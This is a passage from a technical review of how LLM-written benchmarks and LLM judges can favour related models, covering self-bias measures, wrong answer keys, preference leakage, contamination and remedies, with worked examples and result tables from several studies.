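Other model families also had more than one role in IF-RewardBench. GLM-4.5-Air, Llama-3.3-70B and two Qwen3 models all served as judges, and together they wrote the answers to 263 instructions. DeepSeek is the only family known to have written instructions as well, but the full overlap may be larger because Wen and colleagues don't name the models that rated the instructions or drafted the checklists. *MCJudgeBench* has a similar overlap and warns that a Qwen judge's score may partly reflect that a related Qwen model wrote the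 answers.

Judges' verdicts on whether an answer met a constraint are scored against human labels, so a judge can't gain credit by wrongly approving answers from its own model family. If R1-0528 wrote a 60-word notice when the limit was 50, people would mark it as a failure, and DeepSeek-V3.2 would lose credit for approving it. A judge also can't improve its ranking score by preferring its own family's answers, because the answers it compares all come from the same model.

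But the labels can't correct for R1's influence on which instructions are in the test. R1 turned categories such as "Selection" into actual requests, and a related model may follow conditions more easily when R1 words them. People could remove a faulty instruction that R1 had approved, but they couldn't restore a sound one that it had rejected, because they never saw it. If R1 rejected complicated conditions because it misinterpreted them, the test would contain fewer of the cases that related judges are likely to get wrong. DeepSeek-V3.2's score would then be too high even if every remaining label were correct.

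Wen and colleagues give separate results for the 50 instructions from IHEval but not for the synthetic ones, and they don't say how many synthetic instructions R1 rejected. An outsider would struggle to work out separate results for the synthetic instructions, because the data fields listed for the public release identify the model that wrote the answers but not the source of the instruction. Matching the text against the original benchmarks would still leave the 100 synthetic instructions mixed with 64 single-turn requests from real users.

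The published scores allow only a rough check. On single-turn requests, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored well below GLM-4.6 with a checklist (0.359 against 0.429) and slightly above it without one (0.397 against 0.359). DeepSeek therefore shows no consistent advantage, but GLM-4.6 isn't a neutral comparison either, because other GLM models wrote some of the answers and Zhipu AI, which develops them, paid for the annotation.

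A moderate bias could easily go unnoticed in these figures. If DeepSeek-V3.2 had an unfair advantage of 0.10 on R1's instructions, its single-turn score would rise by only about 0.025 and its overall score by less than 0.01. The overlap is therefore a reason to test for bias, though not evidence of it. A proper test would have several model families write instructions and judge answers to one another's instructions.

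## Whether models score higher on tests they wrote

IF-RewardBench can't show whether DeepSeek-R1's instructions gave its DeepSeek judges an advantage, because no other model wrote a matching set for comparison. Researchers have made that kind of comparison for maths problems, exam questions and translation. They call it self-bias when a model does better on a test that it wrote, scored or both than its results elsewhere would predict.

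### Measuring self-bias

A high score on its own test doesn't prove that a model is biased, because the test may simply be easy. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, therefore compare the model with a group of reference models. They divide its score by the group's average on the same test, then subtract the same ratio on a test that people made:

self-bias = (model's score / reference average, on its own test) − (model's score / reference average, on a human-made test)

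Suppose a model scores 0.80 on a test it wrote, where the reference models average 0.64, and 0.69 on a human-made test, where they average 0.60. The ratio of its score to their average is 1.25 on its own test and 1.15 on the human-made one. Its self-bias is the difference, 0.10. The model beats the average on both tests, but by more on the one it wrote.

The team had seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and the reasoning model QwQ-32B, write tests with answer keys in mathematics and language understanding. Each model then took all the tests. The human-made tests used for comparison were MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding, which would be about 6 and 3.5 percentage points if the reference models averaged 60%.

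Public human-made tests are an imperfect baseline because models may have trained on them. If this contamination had raised the score in the example from 0.69 to 0.75, the second ratio would also be 1.25, and the self-bias would seem to disappear. Yuan and colleagues found signs of contamination in two of the seven models in mathematics and four in language understanding, so the figures for individual models are unreliable. The averages are more reliable because the seven models were also the reference group. Their ratios on any one test therefore average 1, and one model's gain from contamination lowers the others' ratios by the same total.

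### Wrong answer keys

To find the cause, the team changed one ingredient of a test at a time.

| Source of bias | Test used to measure it | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Human-written questions with the model's answer key | 0.092 (67%) | 0.055 (80%) |
| Choice of questions | The model's questions, reworded and answered by o3-mini | 0.025 (18%) | 0.008 (11%) |
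| Style | Human-written questions and key, with the questions reworded by the model | 0.021 (15%) | 0.006 (9%) |

In mathematics, the three parts add up to 0.137, which is more than the total bias of 0.103, so the percentages are shares of that sum. They show which source matters most, but not its exact share of the total bias.

The team couldn't afford human annotators for every setting, so it used OpenAI's o3-mini instead when measuring the effect of question choice. If o3-mini makes some of the same mistakes as the two GPT models in the group, part of the apparent effect of question choice comes from wrong labels. The estimate for wrong labels doesn't have this problem, because it uses human-written questions and compares the model's answer key with the human one.

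Wrong answers in a test's key help the model that wrote the key, because it tends to make the same mistakes again. o3-mini marked about 12% of the answers in the models' keys as wrong. On a test of 100 questions with 12 wrong answers in the key, a model that got everything right would score 88. The model that wrote the key might repeat eight of its 12 mistakes and receive credit for all eight.

Yuan and colleagues also prove that models, on average, match their own answer keys at least as often as they match one another's. Suppose a question has two possible answers. Model A answers "two" 60% of the time and "four" 40% of the time, while model B always answers "two". If A writes a key and later answers the question afresh, it matches its own key 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). B always matches its own key, so the average is 76%. If they swap keys, each model matches the other's key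 60% of the time.

The proof holds only for the average. Model A scores higher with B's key than with its own. Model B, the consistent one, gains from writing the key, and it would gain just as much if "two" were wrong.

### Mixing several generators

SILENCER is also the name of the team's method for reducing self-bias. It has four parts:

- **Shared attributes:** Each generator lists features that a question can have, such as its topic or the number of reasoning steps. The generators then work from merged lists, so that no model writes only about its favourite subjects.
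- **Paraphrase:** A randomly chosen generator rewords each question.
- **Label correction:** All the generators answer each question. The model that wrote it reads their answers and reasoning, then decides on the label again.
- **Weighted pooling:** The team combines the tests into one, starting with equal shares. It calculates how well each model does on the pool, then gives a larger share to tests whose scores correlate more closely with the pooled scores. It repeats this until the shares settle.

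The table shows the results for one method of writing tests. The correlation compares models' scores on the generated test with their scores on the human-made one, and a value of 1 means that the two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together. The starting biases differ from those above because this experiment used a larger group of reference models.

| Remedies | Mathematics: self-bias | Mathematics: correlation | Language: self-bias | Language: correlation |
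|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.121 | 0.786 | 0.080 | 0.682 |
| Shared attributes, paraphrase and label correction | 0.100 | 0.837 | 0.052 | 0.715 |
| The same, with equal pooling | 0.022 | 0.922 | 0.008 | 0.795 |
| The same, with weighted pooling | 0.014 | 0.939 | 0.001 | 0.834 |

Across three tasks and two methods of writing tests, the full method reduced average self-bias from 0.113 to 0.009 and raised the correlation with human-made tests from 0.655 to 0.833. It used about 30% more tokens.

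Most of the reduction came from pooling. Label correction alone did little, even though wrong labels were the main cause of the bias. It lowered self-bias in mathematics only from 0.121 to 0.111 and raised the accuracy of the answer keys only from 87.7% to 89.2%.

Equal pooling probably reduces the bias mainly by dilution. The team drew between three and seven generators at random for each run. With five, each generator writes a fifth of the pooled questions, so a bias of 0.100 should fall to about 0.020, which is close to the 0.022 in the table. The bias also kept falling as the number of generators rose, from 0.031 with three to 0.008 with seven. Writing more questions with the same generators didn't reduce the bias under equal pooling.

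A developer therefore gets most of the benefit by using several generators. But pooling only spreads the advantage among the models that wrote the test, so a new model that wrote none of the questions is still at a small disadvantage. Weighted pooling also favors agreement among generators. If most of them interpreted "biweekly" as every two weeks, a test by the one model that accounted for both meanings could get a smaller share of the pool.

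### When the writer also scores the answers

Tests of writing or translation often have no answer key, so a judge scores the answers instead. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues) studied what happens when the same model writes the test and judges the answers. The paper, from Google and ETH Zurich, first appeared in September 2025 and has since been revised.

The team used Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. For each language direction, each model wrote 200 texts, all three translated them, and the writer scored the translations from 1 to 6. The main experiment covered translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. The team turned the scores for each text into a ranking and defined self-bias as:

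self-bias = model's average rank on its own test − its average rank on the other models' tests

Rank 1 is the best, so a negative number means that a model favours itself. SILENCER uses the opposite sign.

| Translator | Rank on Gemini's test | Rank on GPT-4.1's test | Rank on Claude's test | Self-bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 | −0.261 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 | −0.294 |
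| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 | −0.550 |

Gemini's self-bias, for example, is 1.222 minus 1.483, where 1.483 is the average of 1.509 and 1.457. Each model came first on its own test, so a developer looking for the best translator would get a different answer from each of the three tests. The one exception to self-bias was Gemini on Kurdish, where its own test ranked it about where the others did.

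This definition needs no human-made test, but it treats the rankings from the other models' tests as correct. Suppose Claude were the best translator and its own test always ranked it first. If the other two models' tests always ranked their own makers first and Claude second, Claude's self-bias would be −1 even though its test was fair. The figures therefore show that the three tests favour their makers as a group, but they can't establish how biased each test is.

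The team also isolated the effect of writing by scoring the translations with MetricX-QE, a translation measure unrelated to the three models. It isolated the effect of scoring by giving the models texts written by people.

| Role of the model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the texts | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Scored the translations | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
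| Did both | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

All three models were significantly more biased when they wrote the texts and did the scoring than when they only wrote the texts. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound. The results only half support this, because Gemini and GPT-4.1 were more biased when they only scored than when they did both. That comparison is rough, since the scoring experiment used different texts. The table does support giving the scoring to a different judge, which removes much of the bias even if the same model still writes the test.

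### Repetitive texts

The models' prompts specified a topic, length and style for each text to make the collection varied. Even so, each model's texts in Bemba and Aymara were more similar to one another than to the other models' texts.

The team measured this with chrF, which scores how many short character sequences two texts share, from 0 to 100. For each text, it averaged the scores for the five most similar texts by the same model, then averaged the results over all the texts. It did the same with the five most similar texts by each of the other models. GPT-4.1's Bemba texts scored 37.8 against its own other texts, compared with 32.3 against Gemini's and 31.6 against Claude's. Claude's gap was smaller, with 38.6 against its own other texts and 36.4 and 36.0 against the other models' texts. The English texts showed no clear pattern of this kind.

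Some of the resemblance came from broken texts, in which the model repeated the same words over and over. This happened in 22% of Gemini's Bemba and Aymara texts and 6% of GPT-4.1's. One of Gemini's Aymara texts about mobile phones repeats the word "lurawinak" dozens of times, and Gemini's own translation reduced this to a phrase about "various other activities". Gemini removed the repetition from 10% to 19% of its broken texts, depending on the language, while the other two models did so in 5% to 14% of cases. A reader of Aymara would have thrown these texts out, so a basic quality check might have removed part of the self-bias.

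To test whether variety helps, the team ranked each model's 200 texts by similarity to the others. It then compared the 50 most similar, the 50 most varied and 50 chosen at random.

| Scored by | Texts kept | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-QE | Most similar | −0.240 | −0.296 | −0.205 |
| MetricX-QE | Random | −0.207 | −0.240 | −0.053 |
| MetricX-QE | Most varied | −0.170 | −0.195 | 0.045 |
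| The model itself | Most similar | −0.400 | −0.280 | −0.685 |
| The model itself | Random | −0.342 | −0.256 | −0.616 |
| The model itself | Most varied | −0.250 | −0.265 | −0.600 |

With an independent score, the most varied texts produced less self-bias than the most similar ones for all three models. But comparing them with the random selection is more useful, because that is roughly what a developer gets without filtering. When the models scored their own tests, keeping the most varied texts made a sizeable difference only for Gemini. Filtering changes the texts but doesn't remove the judge's bias. It also requires writing four texts for each one kept.

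A model's score can also depend on what else it had to write with the test. When the models wrote a reference translation with each text, their later translations scored better than when they wrote the text alone. The largest change was for Gemini in Bemba, where the average MetricX error fell from 8.5 to 2.7. Xu and colleagues suggest that a model avoids writing what it can't translate. By the same logic, a generator that has to supply a sample answer with each instruction may choose constraints it can meet. *ComplexIF* selected for solvable tasks more directly, keeping only those that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved at least once.

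### How much bias in English?

The two studies' results for English seem to conflict. Yuan and colleagues found clear self-bias on English questions. Xu and colleagues, who also had models write chatbot prompts and score the answers, found little bias for most models when the prompts were in English or Korean.

| Language of the prompts | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
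| English | −0.018 | −0.205 | 0.005 |
| Korean | 0.068 | −0.208 | −0.038 |
| Bemba | −0.385 | −0.218 | −0.180 |

GPT-4.1 favoured itself by about the same amount in all three languages, so writing in a familiar language doesn't guarantee a fair test. The other two models showed much more bias in Bemba. Translation showed a similar pattern. When the models wrote English texts for translation into Bemba or Aymara, no model's self-bias exceeded 0.15 in either direction.

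The sizes of the effects in the two studies aren't directly comparable, since 0.10 is a tenth of the average score in one and a tenth of a place in the ranking in the other. Wrong answer keys plausibly explain why the findings differ, since they caused most of the bias in SILENCER and the chatbot prompts had no answer keys. Without the wrong keys, the remaining effects in SILENCER are small, at 0.021 and 0.025 in mathematics and less than 0.01 each in language understanding. Both studies therefore suggest that the wording and choice of English questions give the model that wrote them only a slight advantage, at least when that model writes English well.

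Self-bias also matters less when the models under test differ widely in ability. Xu and colleagues had the three frontier models rank translations from Bemba by three weaker open models. All three ranked Gemma 3 27B first, Mistral Large second and Qwen3-32B third, with similar average ranks. The risk is greatest when a developer uses a leading model to build a test that compares that model with its closest rivals.

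### Newer tests with different generators

Several projects from 2026 had more than one model write questions for the same benchmark, which gives a more direct comparison. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IndustrialKnowEval*, had Qwen-Plus and Claude Opus 5.5 write 300 questions each from the same 100 Chinese documents about industry. Twelve models answered both sets. The advantage for Qwen models can then be calculated without a human-made test:

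advantage = (Qwen models' score on Qwen's questions − their score on Claude's) − (other models' score on Qwen's questions − their score on Claude's)

The second bracket removes any difference in difficulty between the two sets. The two Qwen models scored 2.2 points lower on Qwen's questions than on Claude's, while the other ten scored 0.5 points higher. The advantage was about −2.6 points (95% confidence interval −6.4 to 1.1), so Qwen is unlikely to have gained more than about one point.

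This is good evidence against a large self-bias for Qwen, but the 12 models didn't include Claude, so the experiment couldn't test whether Claude scores higher on questions it wrote. The generators also had to base their answers on a supplied document, and experts reviewed the questions. Both steps should reduce wrong labels, which were the main source of bias in SILENCER.

*Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) reports a similar result. Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini models wrote 560 questions each, and a statistical analysis adjusted for question difficulty and model strength. No family had a significant advantage on its own questions.

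*From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026), which covers tests of finding anomalies in text, reports almost no bias for four generator families. Its measure is weaker because it only subtracts the other models' average score from the score of the generator's family. If a family usually scores five points below the rest and gains five points on its own test, the measured bias is zero.

An average advantage close to zero can also hide large differences between models. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models use software tools and used programs to check the results. On average, models scored only 0.5 percentage points higher on tasks written by their own model family. But GLM-5.1 solved 71.9% of its own family's tasks and 46.4% of the rest, and GPT-5.4 mini scored 28 points higher on its own family's tasks. MiniMax-M3 and Claude Haiku 4.5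 scored almost 19 points lower on theirs.

These gaps aren't adjusted for difficulty, so GLM's tasks may have been easy for every model. The team recalculated each model's score without the tasks its own family generated. The ranking hardly changed, but GLM-5.1 dropped from second to third. Any developer with several generators can make this check using its existing results.

A test of judges could also favour the model that wrote it. In *RankJudge* (2026), Tang, Liu and colleagues had a model write pairs of conversations, with a deliberate flaw in one reply. The flaws include forgetting an earlier instruction and answering an ambiguous question without asking what the user meant. A judge gets credit only if it picks the better conversation, finds the faulty reply and names the type of flaw.

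The correct verdict comes from the generator's prompt, which specifies the flaw to insert. If the generator applies its own definition of forgetting an instruction, it may write flaws that fit that definition. It could then recognise those flaws more easily than other models if it also serves as a judge. Another model verifies the conversations, but it is given the intended flaw, so it may accept a borderline example that a judge would reasonably classify differently.

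A test may also favour models that work in a similar way to the generator, even if a different company made them. In *AutoCodeBench* (2025), for example, DeepSeek models wrote and checked the coding problems. The checking step, which used the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, helped the reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more than it helped DeepSeek-V3.

### What carries over to complex instructions

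No study found so far has asked several models to write complex instructions for a test of instruction following and then measured whether each model does better on the instructions it wrote. The closest is probably *Towards Generalizable Visually Grounded Exploration of Household Devices* (2026), in which three models wrote versions of the same task instructions. GPT-5 mini succeeded on 12.6% of the tasks with its own instructions, and on 10.7% and 11.0% with the other two versions. Gemini 3 Flash did slightly worse with GPT-5 mini's instructions than with the other two versions.

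The paper concludes that the choice of generator makes little difference. The results lean slightly towards self-bias, but they cover only two models and a tenth of the benchmark, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The instructions also describe what to do with a device rather than setting several constraints on a written answer.

For complex instructions, then, a developer has to reason from studies of other kinds of test. An instruction to write a notice has no answer key, since many notices could be correct. The closest equivalent to a wrong label is a checklist item based on a misread constraint. This is an inference from the studies above, and nobody has shown that a misread constraint causes as much bias as a wrong label.

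If a generator overlooks that "biweekly" can also mean twice a week when it writes the checklist for the maintenance notice, it will probably overlook this again when it answers, and so pass. A model that reads the word as twice a week will fail.

The scoring method affects how much such mistakes matter. Suppose a test has 100 instructions with five constraints each, and the checklist misreads one constraint in each of 20 instructions. The generator repeats its misreading in 15 of those 20, and other models happen to share it in 5. Apart from this, all the models meet 80% of the constraints and pass 40% of the instructions in full.

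| | Constraints met | Instructions passed in full |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | 399 of 500 (79.8%) | 38 of 100 |
| Other models | 389 of 500 (77.8%) | 34 of 100 |

The generator leads by two points, or about 3% of the other models' scores, when each constraint counts separately, and by four points, or about 12%, when an answer must meet all of them. Errors in the checklist affect scores more under this stricter scoring because one misread constraint is enough to fail a whole answer.

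Some evidence suggests that different models interpret the same requirements differently. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of scoring checklists, cites research in which one model's checklists were consistent with each other but differed considerably from other models' checklists. It also cites a study of difficult comparisons in which replacing models' checklists with human-written ones improved judging accuracy by an average of 27%. Both results suggest that scores depend on who or what writes the checklist, though neither measures self-bias.

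Constraints that a program can check should carry less risk, provided the generator didn't write the program. A word limit, for example, means the same thing whichever model proposed it. The risk is greater for constraints on tone or audience, and for conditions that depend on interpreting a text. Having the generator also judge the answers adds another risk, because a model tends to pass its own failures, as Pombal and colleagues measured on IFEval.

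SILENCER's remedies apply to IF-RewardBench to different degrees. IF-RewardBench already has something like shared attributes, because it draws constraint types at random from a list that no single model wrote. Its version of label correction is stronger than SILENCER's, because Wen and colleagues had people revise the checklists, while SILENCER leaves the final decision to the model that made the mistake.

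Paraphrasing is riskier for instructions than for exam questions. If a model changes "no more than 50 words" to "fewer than 50 words", a 50-word answer is no longer correct, and the checklist no longer matches the instruction. Developers can avoid this by keeping the original wording of the constraints or by writing the checklist after paraphrasing.

When filtering for variety, a developer could compare only the text that the model composed, leaving out standard phrases such as "use no more than". Many instructions share these phrases and would otherwise look similar even if their tasks had nothing in common. The most unusual instructions are also more likely to be faulty, so the filter should run first and the validator should check what remains.

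The results from low-resource languages may still be relevant to instructions in English. Xu and colleagues attribute the larger bias in Bemba and Aymara to the models' limited ability in those languages, which led each model to rely on its own usual patterns. A generator might do the same on other hard tasks, such as writing a condition inside another condition. If so, self-bias would be small on simple lists of constraints and larger on nested constraints. A developer with two generators could check this by calculating the advantage separately for each composition type.

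## Training on the generator's data and judging with a related model

A model can have an unfair advantage on a test it didn't write if its training data come from the same source as the test or its judge. The training data may contain the test's own items, such as the request for a notice about the broken lift. They may contain different items that the same generator built from the same constraints, such as a request for a notice about a closed car park with the same rule about closures of more than 24 hours. The judge may also be related to the model that wrote the training answers, for example if a model trains on notices written by GPT-4o and GPT-4o later scores its work. A search for repeated text can find the copied test items, but it will miss the similar items and the related judge.

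### Repeated items

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. It inflates the model's test scores. Developers usually check for it by looking for text shared between the test and the training data, or for passages that the model predicts unusually well. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) warns that these checks are limited when the items are paraphrased.

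Paraphrases are likely in datasets of complex instructions, because models often reword the requests. "Tell residents that the elevator is broken, in at most fifty words" shares almost no phrases with the lift notice, but training on one helps a model with the other. Developers also draw seeds from the same public collections, such as WildChat and Alpaca, so a training set and a test may start from the same requests.

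Even a collection meant for training can contain test items. For *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models on prompts from UltraFeedback, which includes questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. They didn't score their models on TruthfulQA, so the overlap doesn't affect their results, but a later TruthfulQA score for those models would be suspect.

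### Different items from the same source

Yang and colleagues built all 22,280 ImpRIF samples from one pool of facts, conditions and text features, then used 19,915 for training and 2,365 for testing. The model may therefore have practised every part of a test instruction, even if the instruction as a whole is new.

The pool of 168 facts is small for so much training data. If the five difficulty levels correspond to one to five constraints, the training samples contain about 62,500 constraints. If each constraint uses one fact, each fact appears about 370 times on average. The model would therefore be trained many times on turning the same fact, such as Jupiter having four Galilean moons, into a limit on the number of sentences. The samples may also share similar wording because the generator's prompt required every constraint to start with "in the reply", although a model later reworded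 the constraints.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models in two stages. In the first, the models learned from 8,748 samples with worked reasoning and correct answers. In the second, they attempted each of 11,167 instructions 16 times and received rewards for meeting constraints and reasoning well. The table gives the results for the 32-billion-parameter model (32B). The last column shows how much of the gap between the starting score and 100% the training closed.

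| Test | Before training | After training | Gain in points | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImpRIF's own test | 21.4% | 57.6% | 36.2 | 46% |
| SysBench | 73.7% | 86.0% | 12.4 | 47% |
| MedMT | 41.8% | 55.8% | 14.0 | 24% |
| MultiChallenge | 44.2% | 57.8% | 13.6 | 24% |
| FollowBench | 71.6% | 79.0% | 7.4 | 26% |
| ComplexBench | 82.0% | 85.2% | 3.2 | 18% |

The score on ImpRIF's own test is the share of instructions that the model followed in full. The other tests use their original measures, so the gains aren't exactly comparable.

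Factors other than bias could explain the larger gain on ImpRIF's own test. The test targets hidden reasoning, the skill the training was meant to improve, while the other tests also cover long conversations and medical advice, among other things. The starting score was also low, and a model that starts at 82% can't gain 36 points. On SysBench, which uses 500 system messages written by people, the training closed about the same share of the gap to a perfect score as on ImpRIF's own test. The low starting score therefore explains much of the contrast with SysBench, but not the contrast with MultiChallenge or MedMT, where there was also much room to improve.

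A model can do well on the test without being familiar with the pool. GPT-5.2, which Yang and colleagues hadn't trained on their data, followed 62.2% of the instructions in full, more than their own best model.

But scores on the test can still be misleading about how models compare. The trained 4B model scored 49.1%, more than twice the 21.4% of Qwen3-235B, which is almost 60 times its size but did not have this training. On the outside tests, the small model scored lower than Qwen3-235B on SysBench, ComplexBench and FollowBench, and higher on MultiChallenge and, by less than a point, MedMT. A developer who relied on the in-house test would conclude that the small model was far better at following complex instructions.

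The two training stages produced similar gains on Yang and colleagues' own test, but training on worked answers improved the model much more broadly. Training the 32B model only on worked answers raised its score on their test by 20.6 points and its average score across the five outside tests by 8.0 points. Training it only with rewards raised those scores by 22.5 and 1.8 points, and its score on MultiChallenge fell slightly.

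The full training may still have taught something general. The same method raised the score of another reasoning model, a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, by 26.5 points on MultiChallenge and 8.0 points on ComplexBench. Yang and colleagues also report better results in mathematics, but the evidence is weak. On AIME 2025, a competition with 30 problems, the 32B model's score rose from 70.0% to 73.3%, which is one more correct answer.

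The published results can't show how much of the 36.2-point gain came from familiarity with the pool. A developer could measure this by keeping some facts and kinds of condition out of the training data, then comparing the trained model's scores on test items that use them with its scores on the rest. If it does equally well on both, it has probably learned the skill and not just the pool.

ImpRIF's training and judging may also have been linked, because GPT-5 scored the model's reasoning during the reward stage and a related model, GPT-4.1, judged most of the outside tests. Training with rewards alone raised scores on the outside tests only slightly, which suggests that the link had little effect. The risk is greater when a model learns to copy answers from a model related to the judge.

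### How preference leakage works

In a 2026 ICLR conference paper, Li and colleagues argue that preference leakage works through habits of style, format and wording. A student model learns these habits from the generator's answers, and a related judge then scores them highly. For example, the judge might rate a notice as professional because it opens and closes the way the judge would have written it.

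To measure this, the team had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. It then fine-tuned two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, on each set of answers, training them further to imitate those answers. It started from versions that hadn't yet been trained to follow instructions, because the finished versions might already have learned from other models' answers.

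This produced three students from each smaller model, one for each generator. The generators then judged the students' answers in pairs. The questions came from two existing tests, Arena-Hard (500 questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 questions). Because all three generators had answered the same prompts, differences in prompts can't be the reason a judge favoured its own student.

### The leakage score

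Suppose student A learned from judge *a*, and student B from judge *b*. If W(A, *a*) is how often judge *a* prefers student A, the leakage score is:

leakage score = ½ × [(W(A, *a*) − mean for A) / mean for A + (W(B, *b*) − mean for B) / mean for B]

The mean for each student is the average of its win rates with the two judges. One comparison of Mistral students on AlpacaEval 2.0 shows how this works:

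| Judge | GPT-4o's student wins | Gemini's student wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| Mean | 45.95% | 54.05% |

GPT-4o and Gemini each gave their own student a win rate 9.15 points above that student's mean across the two judges. That difference is 19.9% of the mean for GPT-4o's student and 16.9% for Gemini's. The leakage score is the average of these two percentages, 18.4%. The judges also disagreed about which student was better.

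The score doesn't identify which judge is biased. If GPT-4o had rated the students equal and Gemini had preferred its own student 68% of the time, the leakage score would be almost the same, at 18.6%. A score of zero doesn't prove that the judges are fair either, because the score would also be zero if both judges favoured the same student equally.

Human judgments help with the first problem. Three annotators compared the students' answers to 100 of the AlpacaEval questions. Relative to the annotators' majority verdicts, Gemini showed the strongest bias towards its own students, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama.

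### Where the bias appeared

| Judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Averaged over the two tests, the scores were large whenever Gemini was one of the judges and about zero for GPT-4o paired with Llama. The team later added Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The scores were between 10% and 15% when Claude was paired with GPT-4o or Gemini, and close to zero with Llama. Preference leakage was common in these experiments but not universal, and it seems to depend on how distinctive the models' answers are.

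The large scores are unlikely to be due to chance. They stayed similar when the team repeated the experiment three times, and they were statistically significant on the Arena-Hard questions. Their exact size is less certain. When the team reworded the judge's prompt, the Arena-Hard score for GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral students rose from 28.7% to 38.7%. A Chinese version of the experiment averaged 32.1%, compared with 25.7% for the same kind of student in English.

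Smaller students tended to show more leakage. Among the Llama 3 students, the score fell from 26.8% for the model with 1 billion parameters to 23.4% for the one with 8 billion, though the trend was less regular among Qwen models. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mainly learn repeated surface features, such as formatting. This is a concern because developers often train small models on a large model's answers.

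### How closely the models are related

The team tested whether a developer could avoid the problem by choosing a different judge from the same company. The test used Mistral models trained on data from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

| Relationship between generator and judge | How the team tested it | Average leakage score |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | The generators judged their own students | 23.6% |
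| Inheritance, same instructions | The students' answers trained new students | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different instructions | As above, with new instructions | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series | GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro judged | 2.8% |

The inheritance results show that the bias can persist through a second round of training. One Mistral model learned from GPT-4o's answers, and a second Mistral model learned from the first one's answers. As the judge, GPT-4o still favoured the second model. Changing the instructions didn't reduce the effect. A developer can therefore introduce this bias without using the judge's answers directly, for example by training on public data from a model that learned from the judge.

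Using a different model from the same series reduced the bias considerably but didn't remove it. The result for the older series is harder to interpret, because GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro are also weaker judges. If their verdicts were less consistent, that alone could have lowered the score.

The team replaced part of the 30,000 training examples with human-written answers or answers from a mixture of other models. Replacing more of the generator's answers reduced leakage, but there was no clear safe level for the share that remained.

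### Copying answers and learning preferences

The training method made a large difference. Fine-tuning on the generator's answers gave an average leakage score of 23.6%, while preference training gave 5.2%. For preference training, the team first trained the student on human-written data. The student then wrote two answers to each instruction, the generator chose the better one, and the student learned to favour answers like it. Showing a model four of the generator's answers as examples, without any training, gave −2.7%.

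Learning the judge's preferences directly led to less bias than copying its text. In preference training, the student chooses between answers in its own style, whereas fine-tuning gives it thousands of examples of the generator's style to imitate. The difference supports the idea that preference leakage depends mostly on how answers are written. It also suggests that, for complex instructions, a judge's verdicts may be a safer source of training data than its answers, though Li and colleagues didn't test instructions with checklists.

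### What the judges respond to

The judges didn't seem to recognise their students. When asked whether an answer came from their own student, they were right 41% to 53% of the time for single answers and 30% to 52% for pairs, which the team describes as close to guessing. But a small classifier based on BERT, a much older language model, correctly identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. The answers therefore contained clear traces of the generators.

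To find out which traces mattered, the team had Qwen3-8B rewrite the answers without changing their meaning. Neutralising the style reduced the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Changing the format reduced it to 9.8%, and changing the wording to 11.2%. The same changes reduced the score for Llama and Gemini less, from 18.8% to 14.6%, 14.5% and 18.2% respectively.

The bias was smallest on mathematical questions and larger on programming and writing. It was also smaller when judges assessed relatively objective qualities, such as completeness. Constraints on tone are therefore probably more exposed to it than word limits, as with self-bias. Pombal and colleagues' results on self-preference suggest that scoring each constraint separately may also help, but none of these studies measured preference leakage with a checklist.

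### Remedies

For the remedies, Li and colleagues used answer pairs for which people had already chosen the better answer. GPT-4 was the judge, and the pairs included answers from models trained on GPT output, such as Vicuna and Alpaca. The team compared two kinds of error:

error bias = share of the other model's true wins that the judge gave to the favoured model − share of the favoured model's true wins that the judge gave to the other

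For example, suppose people preferred the other model's answer in 100 pairs and the favoured model's in another 100. If the judge wrongly chose the favoured model in 30 of the first 100 and wrongly rejected it in 12 of the second 100, the error bias is 18 points. A judge that makes both kinds of error equally often has an error bias of zero, even if it makes many errors.

| Remedy | Error bias |
|---|---|
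| None | 17.8 |
| Warn the judge to be impartial | 18.3 |
| Have the judge reason step by step | 15.6 |
| Paraphrase the text before judging | 18.7 |
| Apply one general correction | 20.7 |
| Apply a correction based on similar cases | 7.3 |

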